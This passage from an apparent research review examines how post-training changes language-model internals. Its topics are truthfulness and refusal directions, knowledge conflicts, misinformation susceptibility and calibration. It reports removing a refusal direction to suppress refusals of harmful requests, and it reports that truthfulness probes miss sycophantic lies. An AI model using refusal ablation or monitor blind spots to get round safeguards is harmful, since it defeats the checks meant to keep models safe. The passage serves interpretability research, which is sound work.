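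Despite these failures, base models can use tuned states in some cases. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model, answered "False" to nearly all negated statements about cities, although a simple classifier could perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones using the models' hidden states. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is 0 when the answers don't separate true statements from false ones and negative when they rank them in the wrong order. Copying the SFT model's states into the base model, at layer 16 and the positions after the statement, raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. Both base models then did as well as their SFT versions.

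In Apertus, the state at the final position alone was enough, so copying more states doesn't fully explain the contrast with Du and colleagues. A likelier reason is that Laubrock's base models were making errors on the task that the tuned states could correct.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three small instruct models on 12 narrow tasks, then had the unmodified models answer using the fine-tuned models' stored states for the prompt. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, but skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not. The fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on these stored states when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.

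### A direction for truth

Du and colleagues also compared how the models represent truth in general. They averaged a layer's hidden states over true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s).$$

The result is the truthfulness direction, $t$. The further a hidden state points along $t$, the more it resembles the state for a true statement, so $t$ can serve as a classifier, or probe. Adding $t$ to the hidden states or subtracting it can also change whether the model judges a statement to be true.

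The base model's direction worked about as well in the tuned models as their own. On statements about cities, a probe built from base Llama classified the instruct model's states with 95.9% accuracy, against 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe. Over six sets of statements, the base probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the tuned model's own probe to 3.8 points more accurate. The two directions were also about equally effective for steering. Du and colleagues measured how far steering moved a model toward a fully confident opposite verdict, as a share of the full distance, and the two directions' scores never differed by more than 0.04. In one example, steering with the base direction changed Llama-Instruct's verdict on "The city of Paris is in France" from TRUE to FALSE, and the probability of each verdict rounded to 1.00.

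The direction does change for negated statements, and none of those six sets consists of them. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised tuning, a probe trained the same way gave +0.69 and +3.05, respectively.

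Lying to please a user is another exception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false claims, then tested whether the probes could detect answers that a model had changed to match a user's stated belief. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored only 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and fell to 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A monitor trained on plain facts in the base model may therefore still work on plain facts in the tuned model but miss this kind of lie.

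### A direction for refusal

Refusing harmful requests is something post-training deliberately teaches, so a larger change is to be expected. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction $r$ as the difference between average states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. To suppress refusal, they removed from each hidden state the part that points along $r$:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h,$$

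where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. To induce refusal, they added $r$ to the states on harmless requests. They then counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

| Tuned model | Test | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
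| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Transfer from the base to the tuned model clearly failed in Llama-Instruct and Gemma. Du and colleagues also count Qwen as a failure, but removing the base direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the possible effect. In the Tülu SFT version of Llama, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that this model was unusually prone to refusing and that the DPO in Meta's pipeline reduced the tendency. But Meta's instruct model doesn't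 descend from the Tülu model, so the difference between them could just as well come from their training data.

In Llama, the removal test is weaker evidence of a change than the addition test. Base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered that to just 17%, so it isn't surprising that removing the same direction did little in the instruct version. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59% in base Llama but only to 8% in Llama-Instruct. How the researchers chose the directions may also matter, and may partly explain the low similarity between the two vectors. They used the most effective layer and token for each model, and in Llama the token was the fourth from the end in the base version and the last in the instruct version. In Gemma, though, both vectors came from the same layer and the last token, and transfer was still poor.

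Du and colleagues rely on earlier work for transfer from tuned to base models. In that work, Kissane and colleagues found that an instruct model's refusal direction also works in its base model. When facts were patched, by contrast, states from base models worked in tuned models, but states from tuned models often failed in base models.

How far a direction moves may also depend on the training stage. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), supervised tuning rotated the directions for behaviors such as repetition and sycophancy by 25 degrees on average, while DPO applied directly to the base model rotated them by less than 8 degrees. Running DPO after supervised tuning did not restore the original directions.

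### Neurons that regulate confidence

Tuned models often differ from their base models in confidence, and Du and colleagues tested entropy neurons as a possible cause. These neurons are in the last MLP block and have large weights but favor no particular token. They act through the normalization step before the output, shrinking all the logits together, which makes the model less certain without changing how it ranks tokens.

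Du and colleagues used the weights to identify ten entropy neurons in each model. Between 8 and 10 of them were the same in a base model and its tuned version, and the shared neurons had nearly identical weight statistics. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. These results make it unlikely that tuning creates a new set of entropy neurons. But a neuron with unchanged weights can still be more or less active if its inputs from earlier layers change, and the researchers did not measure the neurons' activity or switch them off.

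### Same place, different strength

A normalized map of where a model stores facts doesn't measure the model's confidence. If the log-ratio runs from −2 to 2 in a base model and from −8 to 8 in its tuned version, with the same pattern in between, the normalized maps are identical (correlation of exactly 1), even though the tuned model's verdicts have four times the margin. The maps also don't show how far a given disturbance would move those verdicts.

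Components can change in strength without changing location. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses prompts that assert a wrong answer to compare the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. The ten strongest heads in late layers had almost the same effect in both versions. In early layers, the tuned model's ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing heads for their strength after tuning exaggerates the gap, but the slope relating effects before and after tuning was still 1.33 over the early heads, where 1 would mean no change.

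Du and colleagues' results conflict with Jeong's explanation for Gemma, that tuning had to create a circuit because the base model had none. In both model families that Du and colleagues mapped, tuning reused the existing locations. They did not map Gemma, and their true-or-false task differs from Jeong's sentence completion, but the supposedly new circuit in Gemma lies in a region that was already influential before tuning. The two studies agree that the influential components in Llama stayed in the same place, though they used different sizes of the model. Jeong's flip counts for Gemma are also compatible with Du and colleagues' results, since an answer can become easier to disturb without its location changing.

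Gemma could still be an exception. Laubrock found that post-training barely changed how OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus represented the texts they were judging, but noticeably changed how Gemma 3 did, most of all in the middle layers. However, Gemma 3 is a later generation than the Gemma-2-2B that Jeong studied, and the task was different. Patching between the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B would test the explanation directly. If the tuned model still answered "Paris" when given the base model's states for "France", the base model already had at least the first part of the pathway.

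## When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Du and colleagues found that tuning barely moves the states that carry a fact, but when a prompt contradicts that fact, the model can answer from either the prompt or its weights. Earlier interpretability work traced this choice to a small set of attention heads in the later layers. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) conclude that tuning keeps the same heads and changes how strongly they act, which they call gating, rather than making different heads responsible, which they call rewiring. They also found that instruct models reject a false sentence much more often than their base models do, but reject a false passage only slightly more often.

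### A false sentence and a false passage

The study compares the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model continues prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the longer version, a short passage describes Messi as a professional basketball player drafted by an NBA team. The contextual reliance rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the false answer from the text.

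| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The differences in the one-sentence columns are far too large to be chance, given 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Tuning made the stored answers harder to override, which is the opposite of what the strong hypothesis predicts.

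It is less clear that the base models treated the false sentence as true. The unfinished part of the prompt repeats that sentence word for word, so a model that only copies the earlier text will write "basketball". Tuning may have weakened this copying without making the model better at judging claims. An unrelated sentence in the same position would have been a useful control, because any added text can disturb recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports that models departed from their trained answer in over 60% of cases when context came first, even if the context was irrelevant. Pandere and colleagues also selected facts only by whether the answers were single tokens, so some prompts may concern facts the model never learned. About 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen are about athletes and their sports.

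Both versions almost always followed the passage, and the researchers infer that tuning adds skepticism only toward short, unsupported claims. That may be too strong, because the base models were already near the maximum rate. Base Qwen followed the passage on every prompt, while instruct Qwen didn't follow it on about 93. For Llama, that number rose from about 13 to 35 with tuning. If the passage has a much stronger effect than the sentence, it will change most answers even in a model with larger margins, and the rates will be too close to 1 to show the difference.

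The two prompts differ in more than how convincing they are. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question, while the sentence gives the answer once. Either difference could explain some of the effect.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had found a similar contrast, though they did not study the effect of tuning. They made false evidence by swapping one name for another, producing text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Models often ignored this text but usually followed coherent false passages written by ChatGPT. Given two such passages about facts from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, eight models kept their original answer in only 1.7% to 15.8% of the cases where they gave either that answer or the false one. With one false passage and one supporting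 the original answer, they kept it in 43% to 65%. The swapped names left clues that contradicted the claim, but the sentence about Messi contains no such clue, so models may have rejected false text for different reasons in the two studies.

Later work also suggests that models often follow a well-written passage over a stored fact. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered questions from misleading passages. Of 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name and only 4.3% were correct answers from memory. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models kept their stored answer more often when their memory of it was stronger, as one would expect if a larger margin protects an answer.

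### Comparing the heads and their connections

To find the heads behind the choice, Pandere and colleagues measured $L$, the margin of the false answer over the true one. A head scores highly if a small change in its output changes $L$ a lot. Context heads raise $L$ and memory heads lower it, though many heads do some of both. The researchers ranked the heads in each model and compared the top of the base list, $A$, with the top of the instruct list, $B$, using the Jaccard index:

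$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

They also compared edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Suppose an edge carries the value $e$ on the prompt about basketball and $e'$ when the true sport replaces "basketball". The method estimates how much $L$ would change if $e'$ replaced $e$:

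$$\text{score} \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k} L,$$

where the $e_k$ are $m$ values on the way from one to the other. This avoids a separate patching run for each of the 87,000 to 390,000 edges, but it is only an approximation.

The researchers fixed their decision rule in advance. They count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. If behavior changes a lot and head overlap is high, they classify the change as gating. If head overlap is low, they classify it as rewiring. They use edge overlap only to subdivide gating, into strict gating when edge overlap is high and gating with rewired edges when it is low.

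| Model | Head overlap | Shared edges among the top 50 | Edge overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 38 | 0.61 | strict gating |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 28 | 0.39 | gating, wiring ambiguous |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 35 | 0.54 | gating, wiring ambiguous |

Qwen and Gemma are ambiguous because their edge overlap falls between the two thresholds, where the rule has no label. I would not give Llama's separate label much weight, because Llama is only just outside this range. With 37 shared edges instead of 38, its overlap would have been 0.59. The result also depends on how many edges one counts. All three families have an overlap of 0.67 among the top ten edges, but they range from 0.35 to 0.47 among the top 1,000.

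The evidence about heads is stronger. Qwen's 0.60 is marginal because it averages the scores for two overlaps, eight of ten context heads and seven of ten memory heads. But when the researchers ranked all heads together, Qwen's two versions shared nine of their top ten on the false sentences and all ten on the passages. Random lists would almost never overlap this much. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network, and only two or three per family switched between favoring the context and favoring memory.

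### Switching the heads off

A high score doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the top five context heads and the top five memory heads. They amplified each group, replaced its output with an average, or set it to zero. For example, suppressing context heads should lower reliance on the prompt, and suppressing memory heads should raise it. All 36 effects, from six interventions in each of six models, were in the predicted direction.

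The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about $2^{-36}$, which treats the tests as 36 independent coin tosses. But repeated tests on the same components aren't independent, as in Jeong's stress test. The comparison with random heads is more convincing. Suppressing the five context heads lowered reliance in the base models by 0.83 in Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same layers changed reliance by 0.03 or less on average.

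In the instruct models the drops were only 0.34, 0.12 and 0.10, but these models rarely followed the false sentence to begin with. As a share of the starting rate, the heads matter almost as much after tuning:

| Model | Share of reliance removed, base | Share of reliance removed, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 38% |

This supports the claim that tuning didn't replace the heads, but it doesn't show that a change in their strength caused the new skepticism. The paper describes a small shift toward memory, but the average change in its index of head roles was only −0.009 in Llama and −0.046 in Gemma. In Qwen it was +0.003, toward the context, even though Qwen's reliance on the false sentence fell by 0.425. Because the index is a ratio, it can stay the same when a head acts more strongly but keeps the same balance between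 memory and context. Earlier layers may also send the same heads different inputs.

Copying the heads' outputs from the base model into the instruct model would test this directly. If reliance on the false sentence then rose toward the base level, the change in those outputs would explain the behavior. Pandere and colleagues leave patching between models to future work. They expect tools for steering or pruning heads to transfer from base to instruct models, but they haven't tested that either. It is worth checking, because Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction often failed in the tuned model.

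### Entity tracking and arithmetic

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash and colleagues, includes such a test for a different ability. The task is to name what is in one of seven boxes, given a prompt that describes the boxes and their contents. In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

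| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. The arithmetic models' own circuits were larger, with 175 heads, and included most of the heads in the original circuit. Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of the answer-fetching heads in an arithmetic model and copied them into the base model, which then matched the arithmetic model's accuracy. In this case, the stronger signal in those heads accounts for the improvement. Vicuna, the closest of the three to an ordinary instruct model, barely improved.

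In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose tasks that the base model did badly. Fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. Across three tasks, the edges connecting the circuit's components changed two to three times as fast between successive checkpoints as the components themselves. The researchers conclude that tuning forms a new circuit mainly by changing these connections.

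Part of that ratio comes from how they built the circuits. They kept the top 5% of edges, and a component stays in a circuit as long as any of its edges does, so components tend to look more stable than edges. Still, it makes sense that the two studies differ, because Llama-7B could already track entities, whereas Pythia had to learn most of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia on the same kinds of problem they tested.

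Knowledge conflicts are closer to entity tracking in this respect. A base model can already copy from the prompt and recall facts, so tuning only needs to change which of the two usually determines the answer. The lower edge overlap in Qwen and Gemma is in the same direction as the arithmetic result, but it isn't enough to establish that tuning rebuilt their connections. Training a model on facts or skills it lacks could well produce more rewiring than appears in any of these instruct models.

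### When instruct models accept more misinformation

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about behavior. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. For example, one question was which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argues for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

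The researchers first asked each model the questions without the paragraph. If $Q_{\checkmark}$ is the set it answered correctly and $Q_m$ the set on which it chose the planted wrong option after reading the paragraph, then its misinformation susceptibility rate is

$$\text{MSR} = \frac{|Q_{\checkmark} \cap Q_m|}{|Q_{\checkmark}|} \times 100\%.$$

The table gives the rates, from base to instruct, when the paragraph came in a separate user turn. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine.

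| Model | BoolQ | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.8 → 85.5 | 52.3 → 77.3 | 37.2 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 → 91.1 | 52.7 → 92.4 | 30.7 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 → 86.1 | 68.6 → 84.6 | 28.6 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 79.3 → 89.9 | 54.6 → 84.3 | 33.7 → 57.0 |

When the paragraph appeared in the user's turn, all 12 rates rose, by 21 percentage points on average. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift of trust from the assistant's turn to the user's. That description fits how three of the four models ranked the two roles, but the tuned models mostly accepted more misinformation from either one. The rate also rose in eight of 12 cases when the paragraph appeared in the assistant's turn, and only Llama-3-8B became consistently less susceptible there.

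The contrast between terse and fluent claims explains why Han and colleagues, who used whole paragraphs, saw no added skepticism. It doesn't explain why they saw susceptibility rise, because tuned models in the study by Pandere and colleagues followed false passages slightly less often than base models did.

I think the instructions explain much of the rest. Han and colleagues told every model to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that follows instructions well will choose the option the document supports, even if it would have answered differently on its own. The base models received the same instruction with improvised role tags and no worked examples, and may have been worse at following it. The unfinished sentence about Messi has the opposite bias, because base models readily continue repeated text. In each study, therefore, the format itself made one version of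 the model more likely to give the false answer.

A further experiment, which added a sentence telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, complicates this explanation. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's average susceptibility fell by 69% from its previous level and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, but the four open instruct models barely changed. If the open models had accepted the paragraph only to follow the first instruction, the added sentence should have made them less susceptible. They may have failed to detect the error, or the first instruction may have outweighed the second.

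The measure of stored knowledge is also weak on BoolQ. Without the paragraph, the open instruct models answered only 66% to 71% of questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. If a model with 70% accuracy guesses whenever it doesn't know, 30 of its 70 correct answers per hundred questions are lucky guesses, and a paragraph that changes those answers hasn't overridden any knowledge. Guessing is less of a problem on Natural Questions, which has more options, and some of the largest increases are there.

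The chat template is another difference, because Pandere and colleagues gave both the base and instruct models plain text. But the available evidence doesn't suggest that the template made Han's instruct models more likely to accept false claims in the prompt. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* reports that tuned models became worse at using information from the user's prompt when researchers applied the template. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same base and instruct models on the same false claims, written as sentences and as paragraphs, with and without the instruction to rely on them.

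### The cost of ignoring a true correction

A lower reliance rate looks like an improvement in Pandere and colleagues' experiment because all the contradicting statements were false. But suppose a company moves its headquarters after a model's training data ends, and a search tool adds the new city to the prompt. The model can't tell this line from a false one. If it rejects both, it will keep its correct answer about Messi but also give the company's old location. The researchers warn about this risk but didn't measure how often tuned models reject true corrections.

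There is evidence that tuning can make models worse at using new information. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) followed models during instruction tuning and found that reliance on the context first rose and then fell. It fell while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, which is close to the pattern the strong hypothesis describes. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the decline to training examples whose answers the model already knows, because these reward recall even when the prompt also contains the answer. The rise and fall might also help explain why studies of finished models disagree, since developers stop training at different points.

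The effect of a conflict between prompt and memory depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts had little effect on tasks that need little knowledge but clearly hurt performance on those that need a lot. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested models that turn structured data into prose. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, but still small. Models seem to be much better at rewriting a supplied fact than at using it in place of their own answer to a question.

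*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, because the model can't know which claim will prove correct. By that standard, a model may be right to doubt a true correction that comes without evidence, but the user still gets an outdated answer. For systems that retrieve documents, Pandere and colleagues recommend supplying more evidence with each correction, but their own fluent passages show that this also leads models to accept false claims.

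## The same answers with more confidence

Pandere and colleagues tested whether a model changes its answer when the prompt contradicts it. Tuning can also leave the answers alone and change how confident the model is in them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gets 71.8% right and the instruct version 71.7%. But the probability of the chosen answer differs from how often such answers are right by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the base model and 21.3 points in the instruct model. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) report these figures in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*

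The result is a loss of calibration, not of robustness, since the test didn't disturb either model. A model can become less calibrated without becoming less robust, because a larger margin may help it keep its answer when a user objects, whether or not the answer is right.

### Measuring confidence and its errors

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it gives each option, rescaling these to add up to 1, and using the highest. For open questions, they can sample many answers and measure how often they agree. If 35 of 50 answers to the same question amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but this number is generated text and need not match the probabilities.

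Expected calibration error (ECE) compares any of these measures with accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence.

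Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 questions and get 80 right. Both are more confident on the same 60 questions, where 54 answers (90%) are right, than on the other 40, where 26 (65%) are right. The first model's average confidence is 92% on the 60 and 66% on the 40, so its error is

$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.92| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.66| = 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The second model's confidence is 98% and 86%, which gives

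$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.98| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.86| = 0.132,$$

or 13.2 points. An accuracy test can't tell these models apart.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that reported 80% on every question would have an error of zero here, but its confidence wouldn't show which 20 answers were wrong. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a different statistic, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it wouldn't change if a model inflated all its confidences equally.

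### Three pairs on multiple-choice questions

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe tested three pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, ARC-Easy (grade-school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the most probable option as the model's answer, then showed the model that answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Each cell gives the base figure, then the instruct figure, in percent or percentage points.

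| Model | Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error, answer probability | Error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
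| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

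The answer probabilities became less well calibrated in all nine comparisons. Mistral on MMLU is as clear an example as Qwen, since its accuracy barely changed while its calibration error rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, the two versions of Qwen chose the same option on at least 1,104 of 1,200 questions, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee.

On ARC-Easy, Llama's accuracy stayed at 82.2% and the calibration of its answer probabilities barely moved, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. This reduced the error in its stated confidence from 33.0 to 8.5 points. Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine comparisons.

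That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because tuning seems mainly to have replaced a low habitual number with a high one. Llama's base version gives an average confidence of 47% to 49% on all three tests. Its instruct version gives 90% to 92%, although that version's accuracy ranges from 68% to 82%. The instruct version's stated confidence is even slightly higher on MMLU, where it is least accurate, than on ARC-Easy, where it is most accurate. In both versions, the error is nearly the same as the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy. The higher number is closer to the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy (90%, up from 49%) but further from it on MMLU (92%, up from 48%), where the error rose.

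Qwen's stated confidence, by contrast, is too low. On CommonsenseQA, the instruct version answers 82.5% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence is only 39.0%. On the same questions, its answer probabilities are much less well calibrated than the base model's, so a model can be overconfident by one measure and not by another.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the prompt format. They tested six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU. When both models in a pair received the same plain prompt, the instruct models' error was 13.1 points higher on average. Adding the chat template raised it by another 2.7 points, so the template explains little of the loss. Without the template,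 the loss ranged from about 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 in Gemma 3 4B. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found a loss in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated confidence was worse calibrated after tuning, in contrast to the six improvements above. They asked each model about all four options in turn, and because three of the four are always wrong, well-calibrated numbers would average 25%. Tuning may simply make models state higher numbers, which would explain both results. Higher numbers increase the error when researchers ask about every option, but often reduce it when they ask only about the model's own choice, which is usually right.

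### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

Du and colleagues found no explanation for the change in confidence in the models' entropy neurons. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) look to the training objective instead. Their paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measures confidence as agreement across 50 samples, with another language model grouping answers by meaning where wording varies. The argument runs as follows:

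1. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer 70% of the probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering 70% to 60% and sharing the difference among the other answers would reduce the average cross-entropy loss on the correct answers by about 0.023 per question.
2. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
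3. Pretraining minimizes this loss over a huge amount of text, so it should already have made any improvement that is easy to learn.
4. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with its favorite answer.

There is a full proof that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. The other links rest on weaker theorems and on experiments. To test them, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

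Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through the mathematics problems. The argument implies poor calibration here, because a model can't determine its final answer before working through the problem. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples, so the level of agreement understated the models' accuracy.

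Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or preference training, which don't minimize cross-entropy on correct answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) set out the contrast in *Know When You're Wrong*. A simple case shows the reason. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that chooses A with probability $q$ earns

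$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

on average, and this is highest at $q = 1$. Reward training therefore favors certainty even when A is only slightly better. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can limit this effect, but it doesn't aim for 0.6. DPO has a similar problem, since it trains the model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses and doesn't tie either probability to how often a response is right.

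### Supervised tuning or preference training

Supervised tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so by this argument it could preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by comparing Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two versions of Zephyr, a chat model built from it. One version had only supervised tuning, and the other had supervised tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. The term "instruction tuning" properly refers to the supervised stage, which contributed little to the released Zephyr model's overconfidence.

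In other model families, supervised tuning was followed by worse calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The calibration error was 16.3 points after supervised tuning, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 in the final model, all worse than the base model. The result is starker for Dolly, which Databricks made from the Pythia base models by supervised tuning alone. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) had both families classify causal claims in medical abstracts. With four categories, every version scored close to chance, which Pythia's probabilities reflected but Dolly's did not. The calibration error rose from 0.13 in Pythia to 0.36 in Dolly at 7 billion parameters, and from 0.15 to 0.56 at 12 billion. These models are old and couldn't do the task, but preference training can't have caused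 the increase.

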